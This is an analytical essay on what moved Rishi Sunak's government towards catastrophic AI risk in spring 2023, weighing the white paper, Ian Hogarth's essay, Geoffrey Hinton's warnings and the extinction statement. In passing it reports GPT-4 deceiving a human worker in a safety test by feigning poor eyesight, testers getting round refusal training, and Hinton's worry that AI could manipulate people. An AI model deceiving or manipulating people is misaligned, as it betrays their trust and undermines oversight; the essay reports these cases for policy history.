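# What turned Rishi Sunak towards catastrophic AI risk in spring 2023

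## The government's position in March 2023 and in June 2023

Rishi Sunak was prime minister of the United Kingdom from October 2022 to July 2024. In spring 2023 his government changed how it spoke about artificial intelligence. On 29 March it published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (UK government, 2023), which is mostly about growth and mentions the danger of an AI catastrophe in a sentence about monitoring. On 12 June, in his *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) told founders and investors that the field's pioneers were warning of "the most extreme risks of all". He also said that Britain would host the first world summit on AI safety later that year, and it took place at Bletchley Park in November. The Foundation Model Taskforce, a research unit he promoted in the same speech, became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023, and today's AI Security Institute grew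 out of it.

People have since attributed the change to a newspaper essay, scientists' warnings, the heads of three AI companies, the prime minister's advisers, a group of think tanks and their donors, and the ordinary needs of diplomacy and party politics.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Catastrophic risk is a wider term that covers the risk of any very large harm, such as an engineered pandemic or a crippling cyber-attack, and includes existential risks. In this debate, AI safety means work to keep advanced AI systems from causing severe harm through misuse or loss of control. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which nobody had built in 2023, is AI that could do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Foundation models, which did exist, are large AI models trained on broad data and adaptable to many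 tasks. One example is GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released two weeks before the British policy document came out. "Downing Street" and "No 10" mean the prime minister and his office, officials and political advisers, a much smaller group than the government. The distinction matters because a department wrote the March document and the prime minister gave the June speech.

### The white paper

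British governments use white papers to set out policy, often ahead of a bill. Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, presented this one to Parliament. It laid down five principles for AI: systems should be safe, secure and reliable; people should be able to find out how they work, as far as is appropriate; they should treat people fairly; somebody should answer for them; and anyone they harm should be able to challenge the outcome and have it put right. Existing regulators, such as those for medicines, financial services and data protection, would apply the principles in their own fields. The government planned no new AI regulator and, "initially", no new law. Ministers expected to give regulators a legal duty to "have due regard" to the principles once Parliament had time, but said they might drop this plan if the voluntary scheme worked.

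The scheme regulated uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Donelan wrote in her foreword that a chatbot summarising a long article poses very different risks from the same chatbot giving medical advice. Because the scheme addressed risk where AI was used, such as in a hospital or a bank, it left no obvious regulator for a model whose abilities might be dangerous in anybody's hands. The white paper acknowledged that large language models, the type of foundation model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, were unlikely to fall within the remit of any single regulator, but it called specific action on them "premature".

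Most of the harms used as examples in the March white paper were familiar: deepfake pornography, an AI assistant that recommends a dangerous activity, a credit-scoring tool trained on biased data, household devices that record too much, disinformation, and phishing by low-skilled hackers. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* used "safety risks" to mean physical damage to people and property, and damage to mental health, which was narrower than what "safety" meant by June.

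The March 2023 white paper mentions existential risk in a box about dangers that fall between regulators. The UK government proposed a central risk function, a team in Whitehall that would watch for such dangers across the whole economy. The team would also monitor "high impact but low probability" risks, including "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence" and threats to biosecurity that involve AI. The news outlet Politico counted four words on the subject, "high impact, low probability", though the original phrase has five. The count fairly reflects how little attention the subject received, but it is less fair to the content because ministers were promising to monitor these risks. However, the white paper went straight on to say that a pro-innovation approach "involves tolerating a certain degree of risk".

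One proposal in the white paper anticipated the later debate. To keep track of large language models, officials suggested measuring the compute, or processing power, used to train them. They also floated "statutory reporting requirements for models over a certain size", and put the idea out to consultation. They noted that developers were exploring alignment, the study of how to make an AI system pursue what its makers intend, and wrote that government would have to work closely with researchers in that area. So somebody in the science department already knew the concerns of the AI safety field in March, but the department gave them little weight.

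Three weeks later Jeremy Hunt, the chancellor, spoke at a technology event that Politico held in London. "I think we have to win the race," he said, as quoted in Finextra's *Jeremy Hunt dismisses AI warnings and insists UK leads the AI race*, before adding that Britain should be "super smart" about regulation. He was responding to worries about unemployment, which he did not "buy", according to City A.M.'s *Jeremy Hunt throws out concerns over job losses*. HuffPost UK's *Jeremy Hunt Dismisses Fears AI Will Lead To Mass Jobs Losses* (2023) reported him boasting that the country was known for "going full steam ahead" with new technology. By then an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, whose signatories included Elon Musk, had been in the news for weeks. On 21 April *Conservative British Government Is Seizing the Day on AI* (2023), published by Stanford's institute for human-centred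 AI (HAI), took a similar view of British policy to Hunt's. It described British investment in AI capabilities and criticised Washington for moving too slowly.

### The speech of 12 June

Much of what Sunak told London Tech Week would have fitted into the white paper. He wanted Britain to be the best country in the world to start, grow and invest in technology businesses. He talked about tax, visas, stock-market listing rules and the rescue of Silicon Valley Bank's British arm, and he compared himself with the government that had paid for Charles Babbage's difference engine. The material on safety, about a fifth of the speech, had no counterpart in March.

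Sunak made extreme risks, previously marginal, central to his argument. He said that leading on AI "also means leading on AI safety", and drew that conclusion directly from the warnings of "the very pioneers of AI". He also described the £100 million taskforce as safety research and claimed that no other government was spending as much on it. But he never used the words "existential" or "extinction" in the speech, and he attributed the warning to other people throughout.

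Sunak was just as careful when asked directly whether he believed there was an existential risk, and did not answer yes or no. *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation* (Hughes, 2023) reports the exchange, which took place at an appearance that day with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Sunak began with jobs and misuse by "bad actors", then moved to "capability overhang", by which he meant that a system may be able to do things its creators did not foresee, and then to "very significant risks that some would call existential". He said this was "obviously concerning" and a reason for guardrails.

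Sunak said almost nothing in the speech about regulation at home. He used the word "regulation" once and did not mention the five principles. He neither withdrew the white paper nor added to it. The closest thing to a new constraint was the companies' voluntary promise to give British researchers early or priority access to their models.

The difference in ambition between the two texts is greatest on Britain's role. In March the UK government already wanted to lead "the international conversation on AI governance", chiefly because it expected compatible rules to help British firms export and to attract foreign investors. In June it still wanted to lead, but now on safety. Sunak compared the coming summit to COP, the annual United Nations climate conference, and said he wanted the country to be "the geographical home, of global AI safety regulation".

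### The steps in between

The first public sign of a change in tone came before the June speech, while Sunak was flying to Japan for the G7 summit. He told reporters that AI could benefit the economy and public services, but that this had to happen "safely and securely, and with guardrails in place". The National's *Rishi Sunak says guardrails needed to keep AI safe*, published on 19 May, called the remarks a hardening in tone. Sunak presented them as existing policy, ending with "and that has been our regulatory approach". His official spokesman went further, saying that no country could solve the problem of AI alone and that "the starting point for us is safety", although the white paper had not given that impression.

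Five days later, the UK government published the first official statement of that spring to connect the prime minister with the gravest risks. *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records that Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the American company Anthropic, and that "the PM and CEOs" discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The wording does not make clear who raised the subject. The statement also defends the white paper as a deliberately agile response to a fast-moving technology.

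On the following Tuesday, 30 May, a large group of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Sunak said on camera that people would be concerned and that he wanted them to be "reassured that the government is looking very carefully at this" (STV News, *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*). A week later, before his meeting with President Biden, he appeared to accept the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, but he was also anxious to avoid "scaremongering" (LBC, *Experts say AI could pose same risks as nuclear war and pandemics*, 2023). In these weeks he sounded like a politician responding to a frightening subject that others had raised and that he found he could not ignore.

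The main dates are these.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March | The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, issues an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. |
| 29 March | The government publishes the white paper. |
| 13 April | The Financial Times publishes an essay by Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, on the race to build "God-like AI". |
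| About 19 April | Hunt says that Britain has to "win the race" in AI. |
| 24 April | The government announces £100 million for the Foundation Model Taskforce. |
| 1 May | News breaks that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, has left Google and is warning of the technology's dangers. |
| 19 May | The press reports Sunak's remarks about "guardrails", the first change of tone. The G7 summit opens in Hiroshima. |
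| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement mentions "existential threats". |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, publishes the statement on extinction risk. Sunak says the government is looking at the matter "very carefully". |
| 7 June | Sunak, in Washington, announces that Britain will host a summit on AI safety. He meets Biden the next day. |
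| 12 June | Sunak speaks at London Tech Week. |
| 18 June | The government names Hogarth as chair of the taskforce. |

The prime minister's language had begun to change by 19 May. The extinction statement came eleven days later, so it cannot have started the change, though it may have strengthened it or made it easier to announce a summit.

### How large the shift was

Observers at the time disagreed about whether the government's position had changed much. Sanchez Graells (2023), in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation*, wrote on 7 June that claims of an existential threat "seem to have jolted" Sunak into action and that he was "quickly shifting position". Six days later in the New Statesman, Hayward (2023), in *Is the government's approach to AI hardening?*, was unconvinced and distinguished rhetoric from policy. The government had proposed no new rules and was still pursuing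 lighter-touch regulation than the European Union. He thought Sunak had become more careful to acknowledge the dangers and keener to lead internationally, which might or might not result in regulation.

Hayward was right about the law. Sunak left office thirteen months later without having introduced an AI bill, and his later speeches show that this was a choice. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, given at the Royal Society in October 2023, just before the summit, Sunak (2023) said that it would have been easier to talk about AI's opportunities. He argued that only governments could properly assess the risks to national security, and that AI developers should not be "marking their own homework". But he also said that "the UK's answer is not to rush to regulate", because nobody could write sensible laws for something not yet fully understood, as Quartz reported in *UK PM Sunak warns against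 rush to regulate AI*. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, noticed the same split between energetic diplomacy about future risks and a light touch at home. When ministers replied to the white paper consultation in February 2024, they kept the March 2023 title, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, although they now promoted an AI Safety Institute.

Outside legislation, the change was real. A summit takes diplomatic effort and publicly commits a prime minister. The taskforce is harder to count as evidence, because it predated the shift. Ministers had announced it that March in the Integrated Review Refresh, their update of foreign and security policy, and the UK government described it in the white paper as a way to build British capability in foundation models and harness their benefits. As Hayward noted, the April press release emphasised "sovereign" capabilities for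 public services, but in June the government presented the same £100 million as money for safety research. This was more than relabelling, since the taskforce did later become a body for testing dangerous abilities in AI models.

Comparing March with June may also exaggerate how suddenly minds changed. A department wrote the white paper for the regulators and firms that would have to work with it, whereas a prime minister's speech is meant to make news. White papers also take a long time to write. This one developed a 2022 policy paper that predated ChatGPT, and it responded to comments on that paper from more than 130 organisations and individuals. It may no longer have reflected thinking inside government when it was published. It is also poor evidence of what Sunak himself believed in March. He may already have been worried and said nothing, or he may have given the matter no thought.

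Between late March and mid-June, the most extreme risks of AI went from an item on a future monitoring team's list to the stated reason for a summit and for a £100 million research unit, and the prime minister personally took over the subject from his science department. The shift to be explained is fairly narrow, because the government did not turn to strict regulation.

### Judging the suspected influences

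The Guardian asked at the time what had prompted the change, and No 10 would not say. Its refusal proves little, since press offices rarely admit that a policy has changed, and Sunak was insisting that guardrails had been his approach all along. There is therefore no official account of the cause, and others have offered their own explanations.

Some of these accounts are accusations. One is of regulatory capture, where a regulator or policy serves the firms it is meant to control; the suspicion is that AI companies talked up distant dangers to get rules that suited them. Another concerns effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good, part of which prioritises risks from AI. Longtermism is a closely related view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority, and "long-termist" organisations work mainly on extreme risks. Other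 people tell the same story with pride, as one in which a few well-informed people got a government to listen. Both the accusers and those who are proud of the influence are tempted to exaggerate it.

Four questions help distinguish the claims about what influenced Sunak. Did the influence come before the shift? Did it reach Sunak or his staff? Does anyone involved say it had an effect? Did its wording or proposals appear in policy?

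Timing is the easiest evidence to establish, but also the weakest. It can rule out a cause, but half a dozen things happened between 29 March and 19 May, and timing rules out none of them. Evidence of contact is stronger, though a minister meets many people and forgets most of what they tell him. Testimony from someone who was present would be stronger than either if the witness had no stake in the answer, but few such witnesses exist.

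When Sunak spoke on 30 May of "an existential risk like pandemics or nuclear wars", he was plainly echoing the statement published that day, and he used the comparison again on 12 June. This shows that he knew of the statement, but not that it changed what he meant to do. A word such as "guardrails" cannot be traced to a particular source, because everybody was using it that spring.

The evidence comes in three main kinds, each with a weakness. Official statements are dated, exact and carefully worded for effect. They are the best record of what the government wanted people to hear, but a poor record of why. The joint statement of 24 May shows this limit, since it uses a single verb for the prime minister and three company heads together.

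Anonymous briefings from the time offer more direct evidence of motive. Hayward mentions that in the months after the white paper the government "started briefing it would harden its approach", so some of the reports of a change came from people whose job was to spread them. Readers cannot tell whether an unnamed official is overstating a minister's resolve or his own part in it. Reporters also add causes of their own. Sanchez Graells inferred from the order of events that warnings had "jolted" Sunak, and he uses "seem" to acknowledge this.

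Later recollections have names attached and often more detail, but the people giving them know what happened next. A person who sent an email in April 2023 will remember it differently after a summit has taken place, and anyone who now works on AI safety, or against it, has a reason to recall that a particular group was decisive. Recollections deserve a good deal of trust where they match something written in spring 2023, and are otherwise only leads to check.

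## Ian Hogarth's essay in the Financial Times

On 13 April 2023, two weeks after the white paper, the Financial Times published a long essay by the technology investor Ian Hogarth, "We must slow down the race to God-like AI". Nine weeks later Hogarth was chairing the government's taskforce, which is the main reason people credit the essay with changing British policy.

Hogarth had studied engineering at Cambridge, where he built a robot in 2002 and later wrote software to label images of breast-cancer biopsies. He then co-founded Songkick, a music-technology company. From 2014 he invested in more than 50 AI start-ups in Europe and the United States, including Anthropic and the Germany-based defence company Helsing, and in 2021 he launched the venture capital fund Plural. Since 2018 he had also written the annual State of AI report with another investor, Nathan Benaich.

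Hogarth had tried to influence policy before the Financial Times essay. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, has quoted his 2018 essay "AI Nationalism", in which he asked whether Britain should have stopped Google from buying DeepMind in 2014 and whether it might still buy the company back.

### The argument

Hogarth begins with a dinner in London in February 2023, where he asked a researcher how far away AGI was. The man said it was possible "from now onwards". Hogarth concedes that other estimates ranged from a decade to half a century or more. He writes that he was angry that a few private companies could make decisions affecting everyone alive without any democratic oversight. He included himself in the complaint because he had funded some of the people involved.

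Hogarth uses "God-like AI" to mean a superintelligent computer that learns and develops by itself, understands its surroundings without supervision and can transform the world. He presents the phrase as a more honest name for AGI, but it describes something much stronger. The researcher at the dinner was talking about AGI, so a reader who treats the two as the same could conclude that superintelligence might be just as close. That conclusion needs a separate argument, which Hogarth does not make.

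Hogarth's account of the race is mostly about money and computing power. The compute used to train AI models had grown by a factor of 100 million in ten years, and the models' abilities had jumped with it. In 2012 DeepMind was the only start-up pursuing AGI and received $23 million; by 2023 at least eight organisations had raised $20 billion between them. Their founders knew about the danger. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had called AI the "number one risk for this century" in 2011. Hogarth thought they carried on because they expected success to do enormous good, trusted themselves more than their rivals, and wanted a place in history. He knew many of them personally and reported that many admitted in private that they had found no way to slow down together. He believed they would welcome governments stepping in.

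Hogarth contrasted this investment with the small amount of research on alignment. In 2021 he and Benaich had counted fewer than 100 people working on it at the main AGI companies. They made up about 2 per cent of DeepMind's staff and 7 per cent of OpenAI's. Hogarth considered the results so far mostly cosmetic. For example, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to refuse harmful requests, but determined testers kept finding ways round such training, and the version of GPT-4 without it would answer those requests.

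Hogarth drew a comparison with the first atomic test in 1945. Before the test, physicists had asked whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and they understood enough to show that this was almost impossible. Nobody could do a similar calculation for a large language model. The comparison is a good illustration of how little anyone knew about the danger, but it doesn't show how large the danger was. His evidence that models were already behaving badly was weaker, and rested largely on a safety test in which GPT-4, told to get a human worker to solve a visual puzzle for it, pretended to have poor eyesight.

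Hogarth wanted two sets of rules. Governments could treat useful, narrow AI systems like new medicines, with trials and a regulator. Attempts to build God-like AI should face the far stricter controls applied to gain-of-function research, in which biologists give viruses new abilities. Governments have at times halted that research. He illustrated the stricter rules with a thought experiment he called the Island, in which researchers would work on God-like AI only inside one highly secure facility, cut off from outside networks. Any attempt elsewhere would be illegal, and nobody could sell the results until the system was provably safe.

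Hogarth pointed to CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments have run jointly for almost 70 years, as a precedent. He thought a similar international laboratory would take the profit motive out of dangerous research, and he supported "a practical plan" to turn the AI companies into one. In the meantime, he thought governments had until the end of 2023 to take control by regulating access to the newest chips, because the companies were still waiting for the hardware to train their next models. He urged people in government to question the companies' leaders under oath about their timelines, bring in independent experts to cross-examine them, and obtain full records of the security problems the companies had found.

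He did not expect much of this to happen. He wrote that the race would probably continue, and that it would likely take a catastrophe to wake up the public and governments. He did not mention the white paper or any British government plan, and he gave no sign in April of knowing that Downing Street was becoming receptive.

### How it differed from the pause letter

Hogarth had already signed the open letter that the Future of Life Institute published on 22 March. By the time he wrote his essay, more than 1,800 people had signed it, including the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists behind modern AI. The signatories asked AI laboratories for the six-month pause and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop by themselves.

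Hogarth called the letter's simple, temporary central demand a valuable first step, but he proposed a permanent law against private attempts at God-like AI and a permanent institution to do the work instead. He had more space to explain himself than the letter did, and, unusually for someone making this case, he was an investor who owned shares in one of the companies he wanted to restrain. He announced that he would put no more money into businesses that sped up the race, although he would still fund start-ups working on alignment and safety.

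The letter also had problems that the essay avoided. Some of its signatures were fake, and several researchers whose work the organisers had cited said they disagreed with the letter. Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Bengio, mocked it on Twitter. The Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, dismissed existential danger as "hype" that helped companies attract attention and capital, and wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions. Hogarth reported these objections fairly. He answered that present and future harms overlap, and that an industry spending billions could afford to deal with both.

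The white paper came out a week after the letter and showed no visible influence from it. That is weak evidence of how ministers received the letter, since officials had presumably settled the text by then. A remark by the chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, is better evidence. He said that Britain had to "win the race" when the letter was four weeks old and the essay had been out for about six days, so neither had yet changed how the Treasury talked about AI. Sunak never adopted a pause as policy.

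### Who is known to have read the essay

Readers reported at the time that the essay had been the most popular story on the newspaper's website. Longreads, a site that recommends long articles, picked it the next day, calling it "insightful" and "also terrifying". People in the effective altruism movement shared it, and by September they were crediting it with bringing their concerns to a mainstream audience. This shows that the essay succeeded with the public and with readers who already shared Hogarth's worries, but not how it was received in Downing Street.

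There appears to be no public statement in which Sunak, or anybody who worked for him, says that he read the essay in April 2023 or that it changed his mind. Sunak had worked in finance and may have seen it in the Financial Times, or an aide may have sent him the link, but this is speculation.

Hogarth's public remarks that summer do not support the case for his essay's influence either. In a June advertisement for colleagues, he wrote that Sunak had "stepped up" at a pivotal moment, and he cited the extinction statement of 30 May rather than his own article. But a new appointee has good reason to be generous to the person who appointed him, so Hogarth's modesty is only weak evidence against the essay's influence.

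Journalists have mostly mentioned the essay and the appointment together without saying whether they were connected. TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023), a profile from that September, describes the "viral" essay and then the appointment "two months later", but nobody in it claims that one led to the other. A later and more detailed account, TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), does not mention Hogarth's essay. It relies on two people with knowledge of Sunak's meeting with the company heads in May. They traced his worry to the extinction statement, which the executives had signed, but the statement came out six days after the meeting.

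Reporters suggested in September 2023 that the essay influenced Sunak less directly. In their account, the essay, the pause letter and the extinction statement together led to a burst of press coverage, which pushed Sunak into saying that the government was looking at the risk "very carefully". This is plausible even if Sunak never read the essay. But he made that remark on the day the extinction statement appeared, in response to it, so the essay can have contributed only by making newspapers more willing to treat the subject seriously.

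The essay's language and proposals are hard to find in government policy. Sunak did not speak of "God-like AI" at London Tech Week. His government did not outlaw private work on AGI or turn the AI companies into an international laboratory. The promise of "early or priority access" to the companies' models partly resembles Hogarth's demand that outsiders should see what the developers knew. But Hogarth wanted governments to compel disclosure, and Sunak obtained a voluntary commitment.

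### The appointment and the shares

The government named Hogarth as chair on 18 June. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and would have the same freedom to make quick decisions that ministers gave the Vaccine Taskforce during the pandemic. Officials listed his qualifications as the State of AI report, Songkick, Plural and a visiting professorship at University College London. They didn't mention the essay, but whatever they thought of it, they had reason not to advertise that their new chair wanted to ban some AI work, since ministers had just promised founders a friendly place to build AI companies.

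In the same announcement Hogarth said that AI safety had been "under-resourced even as AI capabilities have accelerated", which summarises his April argument. He repeated more of it in evidence to a House of Lords inquiry on 12 September. *Large language models* (2023), the Communications and Digital Committee's transcript, records him telling peers about the 100-million-fold growth in computing power, the rise in investment to $20 billion and the "race occurring between companies and countries". When asked whether the technology was overhyped or underhyped, he said underhyped. His ideas had plainly reached government by then, but he had brought them in himself.

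Hogarth, who took no salary in office, had narrower priorities there than in his essay. He told TIME that the taskforce would prioritise near-term risks, such as AI coding tools that make cyber-attacks easier and systems that could help somebody design a dangerous pathogen.

Hogarth's investments created an obvious risk of a conflict of interest. In the essay he had described himself as a small shareholder in Anthropic, one of the three companies that had just promised to open their models to the taskforce he was about to run. He had also invested in Conjecture, a firm working on AI safety, and in Faculty, a British AI company. As chair, he might go easy on the models of a developer he had shares in, or steer public money or attention towards the products of a safety company he had invested in.

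The UK government addressed both in a note at the end of its June announcement. Hogarth had agreed to measures that included selling his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools to make those models safe. The note did not name the companies or give the size of his stakes.

Ten days after the Lords hearing, Baroness Stowell, who chaired the committee, wrote to ask how the government had handled the matter. The senior civil servant at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology replied that she had carried out a full review and agreed measures with Hogarth, and that they had both signed a statement setting these out. She declined to publish the statement because it was commercially sensitive, but offered the committee a summary.

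*Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2024), a public version of his interests, appeared in October 2024, sixteen months after he took the job. According to the declaration, he had arranged to make no personal financial gain from his shares in Stability AI, a London company that builds AI models. He would also take no part in procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and would not pass on confidential information from his public role. He kept working at Plural, but stayed out of its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the institute's scope. Stability AI's head of public policy had appeared beside him as a witness at the Lords hearing the year before.

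These are serious restrictions, and selling shares in a fast-growing AI company could cost an investor a great deal. Their weakness was secrecy, because people outside government had to take the details on trust for more than a year, during which the taskforce was negotiating with some of the companies concerned. Nothing in the published record suggests that Hogarth used the post to benefit his investments. The essay also makes regulatory capture less plausible, because a shareholder hoping to enrich Anthropic would not normally propose replacing it with an intergovernmental laboratory.

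### Whether the essay persuaded No 10

The best argument for the essay's influence is that Hogarth would otherwise have been a strange choice to lead the taskforce. Ministers had set it up to build British capability in foundation models, and Britain had other technology investors who could have led it and who had not just publicly warned that building these models was dangerous. When Tech Monitor, a trade publication, reported the appointment, it noted that he had criticised the speed at which companies were developing advanced AI. Whoever chose him must have known about the essay by June and was at least comfortable with it.

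But that is evidence about June, after the shift had happened. Sunak had already announced the summit, and the change in the taskforce's purpose became public before its chair was named. No 10 may have approached Hogarth some weeks earlier, which would put the decision closer to the essay, but the date of the first approach doesn't seem to be public.

Some people in Downing Street also seem to have been worried before Hogarth wrote anything. In *The silent coup*, an investigation for the New Statesman, Dunn (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, met Sunak in early 2023 and played him a convincing fake of his own voice. Dunn also describes Henry de Zoete, an adviser in No 10, arranging for British officials to hear the AI companies' warnings about their own models. He drew on dozens of interviews, most of them anonymous and given about three years after the events, so his dates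 are somewhat uncertain. If they are roughly right, Downing Street was already discussing AI risk when the essay appeared.

Hogarth also knew the researchers the taskforce needed to recruit and the executives whose models it needed to test. His 2018 essay on DeepMind would have appealed to ministers who wanted Britain to have its own AI capability.

On this evidence, it is more likely that No 10 already agreed with Hogarth when it chose him than that he had persuaded it. The essay probably mattered more to his selection than to the policy. It showed already concerned officials that a successful investor with no obvious commercial motive shared their concern and could explain it to a general audience. A message from April 2023 in which somebody in Downing Street passed the article to the prime minister would strengthen the case that it played a larger role, but none seems to have come to light.

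## Geoffrey Hinton's resignation and the statement on extinction risk

On 1 May 2023, eighteen days after Hogarth's essay appeared, news broke that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google and was warning about AI. Hogarth had written as an investor who knew AI researchers, while Hinton was a researcher who had done some of the field's most important work.

Hinton, a British-Canadian computer scientist, had worked for decades on neural networks, programs loosely inspired by the brain that learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer has written. GPT-4 and its rivals are neural networks. He shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for this research, and newspapers called him the "godfather of AI". He had not yet won his Nobel Prize in Physics, which came in 2024.

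Hinton had worked at Google for a decade. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported in the New York Times that he quit to speak more freely about the harms AI might do. Verdict (2023), a business technology publication, described him as deeply regretting his work. Ministers could hardly think he misunderstood the technology, and having just left a large AI company, he had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate its power. But skill at building neural networks does not make anyone good at forecasting their effects on society, and LeCun, who had won the same prize for the same research, thought the fears were misplaced.

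### The dangers Hinton named

As he left, Hinton called some of the dangers of chatbots "quite scary". At a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in remarks STV News quoted at the end of the month, he said humanity's survival was under threat once "smart things can outsmart us". He said AI systems would learn how to manipulate people from what people have written, including all the novels and all of Machiavelli. They would not need to control any machinery, because "they can certainly get us to pull levers". They might keep people around for a while to run the power stations, "but after that, maybe not". He was not sure there was a solution.

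Most of this argument is about how a program that can only produce text might still have power over the physical world, which is a real problem for anyone who thinks a dangerous system could simply be kept away from weapons and factories. It does not cover why such a system would want to be rid of people, or how soon one might exist. Hinton's authority probably made listeners overlook those gaps more readily than they should have.

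Other scientists gave different warnings in the same weeks. Bengio's main concern was people using AI to destabilise democracies, mount cyber-attacks and spread disinformation. Sir Patrick Vallance, until recently the government's chief scientific adviser, compared the possible effect on jobs to the industrial revolution. A minister who followed the news in May would have heard experts worrying about different dangers.

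### What the newspapers made of it

*UK should play leading role on global AI guidelines* (2023), published in The Guardian on 31 May, reports that ministers were changing their position quickly "as experts warn the technology could present an existential threat to humankind". The word "as" could mean "because" or "while". The newspaper cited officials for what Sunak planned to tell Biden, and government sources for why a new international agency was unrealistic, but it cited nobody for why ministers were changing their position. The sentence also refers to experts in general, and the specific warning described in the article is the extinction statement, which had 350 signatories, including Hinton. The article's evidence that his resignation moved ministers is therefore only a journalist's reading of the order of events.

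Verdict made a more definite claim with less evidence. It placed Sunak's "hasty reversal" after the G7 discussions and the extinction statement, but he made his remarks about guardrails just before the summit opened and well before the statement came out.

Hinton may have had some effect through the press. The Independent's *Rishi Sunak*, a report on those guardrails remarks, mentioned Hinton's resignation and Vallance's comparison just before quoting the prime minister. Sunak was talking to journalists travelling with him, who had been covering these warnings for more than two weeks. They may well have asked about AI because of Hinton. If so, Hinton's resignation helped produce the first public change of tone by making the prime minister give an answer, but that would not mean Hinton had changed what Sunak thought.

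### The meeting with Alex Burghart

In April 2026 Dunn reported a more direct route. Hinton had warned Alex Burghart in person that superintelligence carried huge risks. Burghart was a minister in the Cabinet Office, the department next to No 10 that coordinates the work of government. According to one person who was there, Hinton then said that Donald Trump had sent thousands of people to the Capitol on 6 January 2021 "just from tweeting", though nobody thought Trump was superintelligent, and asked what a superintelligence on Twitter could persuade people to do.

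The source is anonymous and was recalling a conversation from years before. But the argument closely matches what Hinton was saying in public in May 2023, which makes the recollection easier to believe.

A former official also told Dunn that the government had at first worried about a "Terminator 2 scenario", with chatbots getting out of control and launching nuclear weapons. Hinton took that risk seriously too but considered persuasion more pressing. If the official remembered correctly, ministers already had the idea of an AI catastrophe, and Hinton gave them a more believable account of how one might start. There is little sign of that account in what the government did next. In October, Sunak warned about criminals using AI to spread disinformation, which is a different danger from an AI system persuading people for its own purposes.

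Dunn dates the conversation only to "shortly after" the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which would put it well before the white paper and make Hinton one of the earliest known influences. The official record suggests a later date. The Cabinet Office (2023) lists a meeting between Burghart and Hinton on 18 May 2023 to "Discuss AI risks", while its list for January to March (Cabinet Office, 2023) has no meeting between the two men. Cabinet Office ministers declared about 80 meetings for April to June, and no other entry gives AI risks as its purpose. Burghart's other three meetings that quarter concerned a citizens' convention on democracy and the vaccine company Moderna, so AI was not a regular part of his work.

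A conversation in December 2022 is possible, but Hinton still worked for Google then, and he later resigned to speak more freely. Dunn's source was more likely describing the meeting of 18 May, and either someone got the date wrong when retelling the story or "shortly after" meant nearly six months later.

If so, the meeting came too late to start the shift. Bloomberg's *Sunak Strikes Cautious Tone on AI in Call for G-7 Regulation* (2023) reported the guardrails remarks at 10 p.m. London time that evening, when Sunak was already in Japan. It also reported that he had discussed AI regulation with other leaders at a Council of Europe summit earlier in the week. Burghart's meeting could explain the remarks only if he, a junior minister, had got Hinton's warning to the prime minister's travelling party within hours, and it could not explain the earlier discussions.

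The meeting could have contributed to the mention of "existential threats" on 24 May, six days later. Dunn does not report that Burghart passed the warning on to Sunak.

Mezha.Media's *AI godfather advises to introduce basic income* (2024) quotes Hinton telling the BBC that he had been "consulted by people in Downing Street". He gave no date, so he may have meant Burghart, whose department adjoins No 10, or Sunak's own advisers at some other time. He recalled recommending a universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen, because he expected AI to take a lot of "mundane jobs" while the gains went to the rich. Sunak's government did not adopt it. This is the only testimony from a named participant about Hinton's contact with Downing Street, and it shows that officials there listened to him about AI's economic effects rather than extinction.

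### The statement of 30 May

The Center for AI Safety, based in San Francisco, published its statement on Tuesday 30 May. In a single sentence, the signatories called for the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", as it should with other dangers to whole societies, and they gave pandemics and nuclear war as examples.

The statement was deliberately short. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that he wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the particular risks and the remedies, and that "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. Elsewhere on its website, the center listed the risks it feared, which the law firm Ropes & Gray summarised for clients that week. The list included the use of AI in weapons, misinformation, deception by AI systems and their tendency to seek power. It also included "enfeeblement",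 in which people hand over so many tasks that humanity can no longer govern itself, and "value lock-in", in which AI gives a small group enough power to make an oppressive system permanent. Only some of these could lead to extinction, and signatories did not have to say which risks they believed in.

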